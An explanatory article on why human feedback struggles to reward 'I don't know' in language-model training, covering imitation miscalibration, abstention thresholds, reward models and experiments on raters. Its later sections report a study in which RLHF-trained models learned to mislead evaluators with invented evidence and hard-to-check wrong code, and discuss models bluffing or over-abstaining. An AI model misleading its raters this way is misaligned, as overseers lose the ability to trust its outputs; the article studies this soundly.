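# Why human raters struggle to reward "I don't know" without knowing what the model knows

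## What a rater sees, and what the right label depends on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give wrong answers as fluently as right ones. One remedy is abstention, which means giving a reply such as "I don't know" when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Developers teach models when to abstain partly through feedback from raters, the people who write, score or rank replies to produce training data. This feedback is hard to get right because whether "I don't know" is a good reply depends on what the model knew, which the rater usually can't see.

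*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives an example of a question about a rare fact, namely which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. Suppose someone asks two models this question many times, and the first names the right station nine times in ten, the second one time in twenty. If both then reply "I don't know", the rater sees identical replies that deserve different scores. The first model's reply deserves a low score because it withheld an answer that would very probably have helped, while the second's deserves a high score because it spared the user a near-certain error.

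Looking up the station tells the rater the answer but not whether this model would have produced it, so it doesn't help them choose the right label.

### Four cases, and which of them look alike

*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) sorts replies by whether the model had the knowledge and whether it answered. The following table adds what a rater can observe.

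| Case | Label it deserves | Rater without the correct answer sees | Rater with the correct answer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows and answers | Reward | A plausible answer | A right answer |
| Model does not know and answers | Penalty | A plausible answer | A wrong answer |
| Model knows and abstains (over-abstention) | Penalty | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| Model does not know and abstains | Reward | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

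A rater without an answer key can reliably tell only whether the model answered or abstained. Some wrong answers will still look wrong, and the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right is their false-positive rate. An answer key lets the rater tell right answers from wrong ones (the top two rows), but it doesn't show whether a model that abstained knew the answer (the bottom two).

A rater can tell even the top two rows apart only statistically, since the weaker model sometimes guesses right and the stronger one sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the reply is equally likely to come from either model in the example. A right answer is then 18 times as likely to have come from the first model (0.90 against 0.05). If the answer is wrong, it is 9.5 times as likely to have come from the second (0.95 against 0.10). An "I don't know" is not evidence for either model if both abstain equally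 often. It would be evidence of ignorance if the second model abstained far more often, but training is supposed to produce that behaviour, so the rater cannot assume it at the start.

The wording of an abstention may not show a rater whether the model could have solved the problem. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) examined 44 abstentions by models trained under different penalties for wrong answers. In some, the model cited a lack of time or effort, while in others it reported a contradiction in its own reasoning. The patterns were similar whether the abstention had avoided an error or had occurred on a problem that models under lighter penalties often solved. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect, because the model has no answer key either and abstains based on how hard the problem seems.

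Models will differ in how many of their abstentions are on questions they could have answered correctly. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence about GPT-3.5. The researchers took a sample of questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and prompted the model to reword each one before answering. Abstentions fell from 51.3% of replies to 19.4%. Right answers rose by only 3.1 percentage points and wrong ones by 28.7, so on net about one in ten of the extra answers was right. Most of the abstentions had therefore been sensible, but nobody reading them could have told which ones were not.

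### How feedback becomes training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a standard three-step recipe that begins with demonstrations, which are replies a person writes for the model to imitate. Training makes the model more likely to produce that text, word by word. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had its trainers write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. Each demonstration reflects what the trainer knows. A trainer who knows the television station will write its name, and one who doesn't may well write "I don't know".

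In the second step, raters judge the model's replies. They may give each reply a single score, say from 1 to 7, or rank two or more replies to the same question. Ranking is simple, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a choice between two replies can hide how strongly the rater prefers one. If a rater ranks "I don't know" above a wrong station name, the ranking doesn't record whether the rater thought the error was minor or serious.

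People cannot judge every reply that training generates, so developers use the judgments to train a reward model, which predicts what raters would prefer. In the common version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the reward model gives each reply a number *r*, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A is one half when both answers have the same score, and about 88% when A's score is 2 higher. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices.

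In the third step, reinforcement learning, the model generates replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The algorithm usually also penalizes the model for changing too much from its starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The reward model's input is the question and the text of the reply. If two models answer the same question with "I don't know", the reward model gives both replies the same score, whatever either model knew. Lambert notes that developers usually build the reward model from the model they are training, so it may well contain many of the same facts. But its training labels come from people who could not see what the model knew.

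RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes a newer method that scores answers against solutions a program can check. He also reports that AI systems now do much of the writing and judging that people once did, although leading laboratories still value human preference data as a competitive advantage. Replacing human raters with AI does not by itself remove the difficulty, because an AI rater that reads only the question and the reply has no more access to the other model's knowledge than a person does.

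### What it means for a model to know an answer

A language model generates a reply by sampling one piece of text at a time from a probability distribution, so it can give different answers to the same question. In practice, "what the model knows" means the probability that its answer to a question is right, which researchers estimate by asking the question many times. A knowledge probe is a test that does this and labels the question as known or unknown for a particular model.

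The label depends heavily on the cut-off. Cheng and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and, in their main experiments, counted the question as known only if all ten were right. The first model in the example, right nine times in ten, would pass that test only about 35% of the time. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tested a model on the codes for medical and genetic terms, and counted a term as "latent knowledge" if at least one of 50 answers was right. The second model, right one time in twenty, would pass that test about 92% of the time. Both models would therefore usually count as ignorant under the strict rule and as having knowledge under the loose one. Neither cut-off is a mistake, since the studies had different purposes. For training, the sensible cut-off depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and is called the abstention threshold.

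Whether a model answers a question correctly can also depend on the wording. Faghih and colleagues gave 13 models several phrasings of the same questions, with the randomness in the replies switched off. For about 30% of the SimpleQA questions, GPT-4.1's replies received at least two different grades (right, wrong or not attempted) across the phrasings. Its average accuracy hardly changed (38.3% on the original wordings, 37.4% across all of them) because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Even a rater who learned that the model knew the answer to one phrasing would still be unsure whether it knew the answer to another.

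The right label also depends on how long the model reasons before it replies. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as knowing a fact only if most of its answers are right on each of four questions about it, two of which run in reverse, from the answer back to the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95–98% of the facts when given the passage leading up to them, but without reasoning first, they failed the four-question standard on 25–33%. Across the models studied, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. An "I don't know" that is fair for a quick reply may therefore be over-abstention when the model has time to reason.

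Labels for abstentions should depend on what a model can produce, although there is a case for defining knowledge by what it holds internally. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, trained a classifier on the internal activity of three small open models to judge which candidate answers were right. On 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. This shows that a model can store an answer it doesn't produce, but a user gains nothing from such an answer. Penalising the model for saying "I don't know" in these cases would push it towards one of its wrong answers.

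Consistency isn't enough either. *KScope* (2025) has a separate category for models that consistently give the same wrong answer. Such a model would name the same wrong station every time, and only comparing its answer with the correct one would show that it should have abstained.

### Neighbouring behaviours, and two measures of confidence

Models also decline to answer for other reasons. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) group the reasons for abstaining under the query, the model's knowledge and human values. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) give an example of each: asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out without saying which version, asking who wrote a novel that does not exist, and asking for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock.

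A rater can judge the first and last of these from the question alone. The non-existent novel is also easier to label than the television station, because no model can know its author and a search would show that the novel doesn't exist. Questions about what the survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) classifies as unknown to humans are easier too, because "I don't know" is right for every model. Labeling is hard when a fact is on record somewhere and some models know it but others don't.

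Refusing a harmful request is different from saying "I don't know", but the two behaviours may not be fully separate inside a model. Itai and colleagues found that in small models they could raise or lower abstention for one reason by adjusting internal activity associated with another. Training a model to refuse harmful requests might therefore change how often it says "I don't know", though their experiment involved no training.

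Hedging means giving an answer while marking it as uncertain, as in "I think it may be". Wen and colleagues count expressions of uncertainty as a form of abstention, but a hedged reply, unlike "I don't know", gives the rater an answer to check. If the model hedges on the television station, a rater with the answer key can see whether the hedged answer is right.

The usefulness of hedges depends on two properties that are easy to confuse. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. Discrimination is the ability to separate the questions a model will get right from those it will get wrong. Yona and colleagues describe a model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the reverse in several open models,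 whose confidence separated right from wrong answers well but matched their actual accuracy poorly. In an extreme case, a model would state 99% confidence in its right answers and 95% in its wrong ones, and a cut-off at 97% would let it abstain on exactly the questions it would get wrong.

Abstention therefore depends on discrimination, the model's ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. When discrimination is weak, reducing errors means withholding many right answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate had to discard 52% of its right answers to bring that rate down to 5%. A right answer in the simulation had a 71% chance of carrying higher confidence than a wrong one, which is at the low end of the 70–85% they found in published studies of factual questions. Feedback that only makes a model hedge more often can match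 its tone to its average error rate without improving its discrimination.

### OpenAI's statement of the problem in 2022

In the November 2022 post that introduced ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote that the model sometimes gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and listed three reasons why this was hard to fix. There was no source of truth during reinforcement learning. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Supervised training, in which the model imitates human demonstrations, misled it because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the demonstrator knows. OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT might claim not to know an answer and then give it correctly when the question was slightly rephrased.

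Of these reasons, only the lack of a source of truth has become less of a problem, because developers can now supply one wherever they have questions with known answers. Over-abstention remains a risk for any method that rewards caution without checking what is lost when the model abstains. The mismatch between demonstrator and model is built into imitation, and a better-informed demonstrator does not fix it, because a trainer who can supply more obscure facts will more often demonstrate confident answers that the model cannot produce itself.

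OpenAI gave that last reason only for supervised training, not for rankings or reinforcement learning. In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman suggested using reinforcement learning to teach a model when to express uncertainty.

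## Theory: which kinds of feedback need to know what the model knows

Schulman begins his case for reinforcement learning by pointing out that a model trained by imitation copies the trainer's choice of when to answer as well as the trainer's words. Only some forms of feedback on the model's own replies can avoid this problem.

### Why imitation miscalibrates a model

The AI researcher Leo Gao made the argument in a 2021 blog post, *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. Behavior cloning is another name for training on demonstrations. If the demonstrators know more than the model about a subject, they rarely need to ask for information or admit ignorance, so the model learns to do so just as rarely. It then has to fill the gaps in its knowledge with guesses, which it states as confidently as the demonstrators stated facts.

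Gao expresses this with a standard identity from probability theory:

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h)

Here *x* is what the demonstrator writes, *h* is a fact the demonstrator knew and the model does not, and the sum runs over every value *h* might have. Sampling a reply from the left-hand side is the same as guessing a value of *h* and then writing what someone who had observed that value would write. A model that gives one television station a 40% chance and another 30% will name the first station 40% of the time, in the tone of a demonstrator who had looked up the answer.

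Suppose trainers can answer 90 out of 100 questions about television history and write "I don't know" for the other ten, while the model would get only 20 right. If the model learns to say "I don't know" as often as they do, it will answer 90 questions and get at least 70 wrong. If the trainers instead know 20 answers and the model knows 90, the model will abstain 80 times and withhold at least 70 right answers. Gao considered withholding right answers less dangerous than giving wrong ones, though it could lead people to underestimate the model. The same model can make both errors on different subjects.

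Giving the model every document the demonstrator saw would not be enough, because the two may also differ in ability. In Gao's example, a person and a model can both use a calculator for a small penalty. The model will copy how often the person uses it, even if the model is much better or worse at mental arithmetic than the person.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives a formal version. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but it never sees what the expert knew. When the model takes over, it picks each box equally often and finds the frog half the time. Yet it predicts the prize with certainty whichever box it opens, because every box opened in the recordings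 held the prize. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was, and the model wrongly treats its own choice as evidence too.

A language model can make the same mistake with text, since each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. After it names a station, it may continue as though a well-informed person had named it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a similar case in which a model imitates a stock trader who has private information. The model is as likely to lose money as to make it, but it predicts a profit from every trade.

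Ortega and colleagues note that the problem shrinks when the model's own observations reveal what the expert knew. It may also shrink for factual questions, since facts that are obscure to people are often obscure to models too. Copying trainers' abstentions could then teach a model something about which questions are hard. It would teach the wrong behavior on questions where the trainers know the answer and the model doesn't, or the reverse.

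Schulman applied the argument to chatbots in an April 2023 talk at the University of California, Berkeley. According to The Decoder, he described a trained language model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a network of stored facts, and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) as teaching the model how to use it. If the model already has *Star Wars* stored as science fiction, a demonstration that gives this genre teaches it to report what it knows. If a demonstration correctly names *Solo* as the spin-off film about Han Solo, but the model has no such fact stored, it learns to produce a title when it doesn't know the answer.

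Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument at greater length. When a demonstration contains a fact the model lacks, the model may just memorise that question and answer, which does little harm. But developers want training to carry over to new questions, and in this case the habit of making up an answer carries over. Goldberg limited the claim to questions that a model must answer from memory. It doesn't apply to summarising a supplied text, where the trainer and the model have the same information, or to writing fiction.

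Replacing the human demonstrator with a stronger model does not solve the problem. In 2023 many developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's replies, and Schulman predicted that this would make them hallucinate more. Goldberg added that such a model may also learn to abstain on questions it could answer, because the stronger model did not know the answers.

### Objections to the imitation argument

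Some commenters on Goldberg's post were not convinced. One pointed out that Schulman's picture treats the stored facts as fixed, whereas developers usually adjust all of a model's weights during fine-tuning, so training on the *Solo* example might add the missing fact. The commenter compared this to more pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, which they believed does not teach a model to make things up.

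Fine-tuning may well teach the model the fact, but that helps only with questions about that fact. The demonstrations for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, covered about 13,000 prompts, a tiny fraction of what users might ask. Only experiments can show whether the habit of answering spreads to other questions, and Lin and colleagues (2024) found that training on unfamiliar knowledge can encourage hallucination.

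*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that pretraining leads to errors even when the training text contains none. The result applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and to models whose probabilities roughly match the training text. For these, the error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Adding "I don't know" replies to the training text does not remove this lower bound.

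Another reader cited the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Its Figure 4 shows the model trained only on demonstrations making up less than the models trained with RLHF, which seems to contradict Schulman and Goldberg. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) accompanied the paper, and the figures in OpenAI's summary show a large gap. The original GPT-3 made things up in 41.4% of cases, the demonstration-trained model in 7.8% and InstructGPT in 17.2%. (The paper itself gives 21% for InstructGPT.)

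However, these rates come from closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a document, in which a reply should contain only information from the supplied text. The trainer has no facts that the model lacks, so the imitation argument gives no reason to expect harm. Goldberg's post describes imitation as very effective for this kind of task. The result does show that RLHF can make a model invent more where a rater could in principle have checked every claim.

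The order was different on questions answered from memory. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, GPT-3 scored 0.224, the demonstration-trained model 0.206 and InstructGPT 0.413. These scores fit the argument better but support it only weakly, because avoiding a popular myth is different from recognising that one has never learned an obscure fact. When Ouyang and colleagues told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the RLHF models tended to give truthful but uninformative replies. That could reflect better tracking of their own knowledge or just more caution.

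A third reader defended RLHF by noting that Figure 4 combines models of different sizes. According to that reader, the paper's appendix shows that the demonstration-trained model fabricated less than the RLHF model only at the largest size. The kind of task is a better defense because it would hold even if the gap appeared at every size.

### Scoring outcomes needs only the truth

Suppose a developer scores the model's own replies, giving *R* for a right answer, *A* for abstaining and *W* for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns *pR* + (1 − *p*)*W* on average. This exceeds *A* when

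p > (A − W) / (R − W)

The right-hand side is the abstention threshold. A grader can give the scores without knowing *p*, by checking answers against a key and giving every "I don't know" the same *A*. The model's knowledge affects its scores through how often its answers are right.

The two models from the earlier example, one right nine times in ten and the other one time in twenty, show how the choice of scores matters. Abstaining earns 0 in every row of the table.

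| Scores for right, abstain, wrong | Threshold | Average for answering, 90% model | Average for answering, 5% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | 50% | 0.80 | −0.90 |
| 1, 0, −3 | 75% | 0.60 | −2.80 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0% | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Under either of the first two schemes, the better-informed model does better by answering and the less-informed one by abstaining, even though the grader treats their abstentions identically. The third scheme is ordinary right-or-wrong grading, under which a model gains from guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

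Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies from 1 to 10, but an abstention may still score below a reply containing invented facts. Benchmarks are tests rather than training, but developers use them to choose between models and training methods. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the SimpleQA benchmark. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

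To obtain a threshold *t*, Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) Giving 1 for a right answer, *t* for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive, so a 75% threshold could also be set by giving 75% credit for abstaining and no penalty for errors.

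Someone still has to choose *t*, and the best value depends on how much harm an error would do. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit. Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend stating the scores in the question, so that a model can abstain more when errors are more serious.

Reinforcement learning from outcome scores also can't reward abstention if the model never abstains, and Goldberg points out that a model may never say "I don't know" on its own. Developers can first teach the phrase through demonstrations and then use outcome scores to train the model when to say it. Schulman proposed the same two steps.

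The trainers' answers are still useful under this approach. Goldberg suggests letting the model write its own reply and using another model to check whether it means the same as the trainer's answer. The trainer's answer is then used to grade the reply, so the model never has to imitate an answer containing facts it doesn't know.

A model may be unable to act on a sound incentive. Yona and colleagues describe a model that is right 60% of the time and equally confident in every answer. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, answering earns 0.2 on average, so the model should answer everything. If a wrong answer scores −3 instead, answering loses 0.6 on average, so it should abstain on everything. Each policy is optimal for that model under its scoring, but neither separates what the model knows from what it doesn't. Outcome scores reward that separation where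 a model can make it or learn to make it. Otherwise, they only change how often the model abstains.

The scheme is also harder to apply to long replies. Schulman noted that these often mix right and wrong content, such as one mistake in a hundred lines of code. Kalai and colleagues count any reply with at least one falsehood as an error, though they acknowledge that grading by degree of error would be more natural for a request such as "write a biography".

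### Scoring a lone "I don't know"

The outcome scheme gives every abstention the same score. A rater who has to score a single "I don't know" from 1 to 7 may instead try to judge whether the model should have answered. Without knowing the model's *p*, many raters will probably judge by whether the question seems easy to them.

Suppose right answers score 1 and wrong ones −3, and raters give an abstention −1 when they know the answer themselves and 0.5 when they do not. The threshold formula then gives 50% on questions the raters find easy and 87.5% on those they find hard. The model would learn to abstain more on questions that puzzle the raters, even where its own chance of being right is the same. If raters gave every abstention the same score, the threshold would be the same for every question.

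### What rankings lose

Rankings do not record the sizes of the rewards. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI specifies only that a right answer is better than abstaining and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. Any confidence threshold between 0 and 1 for answering fits that order.

A reward model turns rankings back into numbers. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula shows that the difference between two replies' scores equals the logarithm of the odds:

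r_A − r_B = log(P / (1 − P))

where *P* is the chance that the rater prefers A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model as logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to these differences. Adding the same number to every score changes no prediction, and Ouyang and colleagues used that freedom to give demonstrations an average score of 0. The abstention threshold does not depend on such shifts either. It depends on two margins, namely how far a right answer scores above "I don't know" and how far "I don't know" scores above a wrong answer.

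The following calculations are illustrations, not published results. Suppose raters have an answer key and never make mistakes. Each time, they compare one answer with "I don't know", so right answers always beat it and wrong answers always lose to it.

Consider first a reward model that cannot tell whether an answer is right. For answers that look a certain way to it, it finds that a share *q* beat "I don't know". Training makes its predictions match that share, so it learns to score such answers above abstaining by

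log(q / (1 − q))

This margin is about 2.2 when *q* is 0.9, 0.4 when *q* is 0.6 and −0.8 when *q* is 0.3. It is positive whenever *q* exceeds one half. A developer who wanted a threshold of 75% would want the model to abstain when its chance of being right is 60%, but this reward model gives answering the higher reward. More rankings of this kind would not correct the problem, because they don't record how bad an error is.

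The estimate *q* also comes from the reward model, while the choice to answer should depend on the trained model's own chance *p* of being right. If the model that is right one time in twenty names a plausible station that the reward model puts at 0.6, it earns more than by abstaining. The better-informed model is right nine times in ten, but if it names a less plausible station that the reward model puts at 0.3, it earns less than it would have with "I don't know".

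The gap may be small when the two models have similar knowledge, as they might if one was built from the other. But Ouyang and colleagues used only reward models with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), even to train a model with 175 billion. Reinforcement learning can also widen the gap by training the model to give answers that the reward model scores too highly. Gao raised this general danger in the 2021 post, but noted that a correct reward would favour calibration.

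Suppose instead that the reward model can recognise right answers perfectly. Let *a* be the margin of a right answer over "I don't know" and *b* the margin of "I don't know" over a wrong answer. The threshold formula becomes *b*/(*a* + *b*). Because the raters always make the same choices, the training loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit, keeps falling as either margin grows, so no pair of values minimises it.

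One reward model might have margins of 2 and 6, and another 6 and 2. Both rank every pair correctly, and if the two kinds of comparison are equally common, both have the same loss. Yet the first gives a threshold of 75% and the second 25%. Regularisation decides between them. It keeps a model's scores from growing without limit, for example by penalising large values or stopping training early. If the penalty treats both margins alike, the more common kind of comparison will end up with the larger one. A dataset with many wrong answers ranked below "I don't know" would then produce a more cautious model, although nobody had decided to treat errors as more serious.

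Real raters disagree, which gives the margins definite sizes. Those sizes reflect how consistently raters prefer one reply, which need not match how much better it is. Suppose raters choose a right answer over "I don't know" 95% of the time and "I don't know" over a wrong answer 75% of the time, perhaps because they miss some errors. The margins are then 2.94 and 1.10, and the threshold is 27%. If the raters made the same choices, the threshold would be the same even if they all regarded errors as disastrous. This helps explain Schulman's complaint, reported by The Decoder, that rankings give no effective signal of how much better one answer is than another.

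Raters' habits can shift the threshold too. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a reward model can treat raters' default preferences, such as for familiar formats or concise answers, as part of a reply's quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that raters may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If such a habit adds 1 to the score of any confident answer, the reward model that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones will score answering higher once *q* passes 27%, instead of 50%.

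Raters may also disagree about whether "I don't know" is better than an answer that is probably right. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that comparisons of two replies cannot reveal groups of raters with different preferences, and that rankings of at least three replies are necessary. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of four to nine replies, but they trained their reward model on the pairs within each ranking.

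### How rater error moves the threshold

Outcome scores avoid these problems only if the grader knows which answers are right. Suppose a human rater does the grading without a reliable key, accepting wrong answers at rate *f* (the false-positive rate) and rejecting right ones at rate *m*. This is again an illustration, with both rates constant across questions. The rater accepts the model's answer with probability

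p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Under scores meant to produce a threshold *t*, answering pays when this probability exceeds *t*. Solving for *p* gives the threshold the model actually faces:

p > (t − f) / (1 − m − f)

The formula assumes that raters accept right answers more often than wrong ones. If raters make no errors, it reduces to *t*. Suppose the developer wants a threshold of 0.75 and raters reject one right answer in ten. If they accept 41% of wrong answers, the threshold drops only to 0.69. If they accept 65%, it drops to 0.40. A model with an even chance of being right would then gain by answering, since raters would accept its answers 77.5% of the time.

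Once *f* reaches *t*, the effective threshold is zero and the model should never abstain, because raters accept wrong answers often enough that even a certainly wrong answer scores at least as well, on average, as abstaining. A higher intended threshold leaves more room for raters to accept wrong answers but less room for them to reject right ones. If they reject right answers at a rate of 1 − *t* or more, the model should never answer; for a threshold of 0.9, that rate is one right answer in ten.

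In practice, the false-positive rate may change during training, because a model that cannot become more accurate can still become more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tests for this by comparing how often people accept wrong answers before and after training. Schulman also warned that RLHF relies on human approval, which favours answers that sound right. If *f* rises, the threshold falls, and the same scores that encouraged a model to abstain may later encourage it to bluff.

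### What each kind of feedback requires

In the table, "judged" means the rater tries to decide whether each abstention was appropriate. An outcome score gives all abstentions the same reward.

| Feedback | What the rater must know | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The model's chance of being right, and the intended threshold | The model copies when the trainer answers or abstains |
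| Judged score of a lone "I don't know" | The model's chance of being right, and the intended threshold | The score follows what the rater finds easy or hard |
| Ranking of an answer against "I don't know" | Whether the answer is right, though even this does not fix the threshold | Rater errors and habits also affect the margins |
| Outcome score | Whether the answer is right | Accepting wrong answers lowers the threshold, and rejecting right ones raises it |

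## Experiments on people: spotting wrong answers and guessing what a model knows

Researchers have tested how well people can tell whether an answer is right and, much less often, how well they can tell what a model knows. Many of these experiments use models that are now several generations old, which weakens their findings about people less than their findings about models.

### Abstentions are easy to see, and wrong answers are not

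In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark 900 texts for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes and refusals of reasonable requests for whatever reason. A separate group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by models with 6 to 52 billion parameters.

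The crowdworkers agreed much more about refusals (0.94) than about factual errors (0.64), on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The figures show that almost everyone can recognize a refusal, while a factual error takes effort to find. They don't show whether the raters were right, since several people can accept the same false claim.

The researchers also estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Training a model on such scores would push it towards answering when it should abstain. However, the study doesn't show that raters undervalue a justified "I don't know". A model that declines to summarise an article it has just received has failed at the task, so the raters were right to mark it down.

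In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to reply either cautiously or authoritatively. The researchers labelled 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did and missed more of them in assertive replies.

The cautious replies produced an odder result. By the researchers' labels, they contained fewer factual errors than ordinary replies, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers thought they contained more. A model that hedged would therefore have lost credit for errors it had not made. (The comparison leaves out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% of replies to 24%.)

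One explanation is that raters form a general impression of a reply and let it colour their judgment of the facts. The researchers tested this by showing some sound replies under the wrong prompt. They told raters to judge the facts regardless of the request, but raters still marked these replies as less factual. Raters who find a hedged reply unhelpful may likewise mark it as less factual.

Overall scores rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), but that alone doesn't show that raters were rewarding tone, because better replies may also sound more assertive. The researchers knew what they were testing when they wrote their own labels, and they say these labels are not strictly unbiased.

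In a more recent experiment, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared true answers, false answers and abstentions directly. They showed 599 people a series of 18 replies to general-knowledge questions from TruthfulQA. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a true and a false answer to each question, and each abstention was one sentence saying that the system was unable to answer. Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false answers, and least satisfied with abstentions.

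Participants preferred the false answers to abstentions even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Better error-spotting would not fully solve this problem, because some people will notice that an answer is doubtful and still prefer it to no answer. Some participants saw abstentions that gave a reason, such as a lack of relevant information. Giving a reason raised satisfaction when abstentions were rare but not when they were frequent.

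Participants also rated the answers of a system that sometimes abstained as no more accurate than those of a system that never did. They did not treat abstention as a sign of care, even though a system that declines questions it is unsure about should give more trustworthy answers to the rest.

These participants were reporting their satisfaction as users. Raters who produce training data usually follow written guidelines, and a guideline that ranks "I don't know" above a wrong answer could reverse the order, but only when raters recognise that the answer is wrong.

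### Training on approval makes wrong answers harder to catch

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* measured how RLHF changed people's false-positive rate on reading comprehension and programming, using models with 7 billion parameters.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators through Upwork, a site for freelancers. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. The evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgments.

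The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using either a reward model that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments or one that had learned from general preferences between chatbot replies. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how the students checked programs.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | False-positive rate, before and after RLHF |
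|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task, but evaluators approved their work more often. In the first reading setting, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. False positives in that setting rose from 41% to 65%, the same increase that made guessing worthwhile in the earlier example of rater error.

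The evaluators were no less careful after the models were trained. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's code. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test the evaluators thought of.

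When the researchers rewarded the models for actually being correct, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled evaluators far less often, so reinforcement learning alone was not the cause.

The time limit probably explains much of the evaluators' difficulty. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), too much to read carefully in three minutes. The dataset's correct answers came from people who had no time limit, so humans were able to answer the questions. Still, raters in practice may also be rushed. The researchers point out that users who compare chatbots online often spend about a minute doing so.

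The experiment shows that training models for human approval can make their wrong answers more persuasive. Because the models had no way to abstain, it doesn't show that a model that used to say "I don't know" will start bluffing. Larger models might also behave differently, either because they have less need to mislead or because they are better at it.

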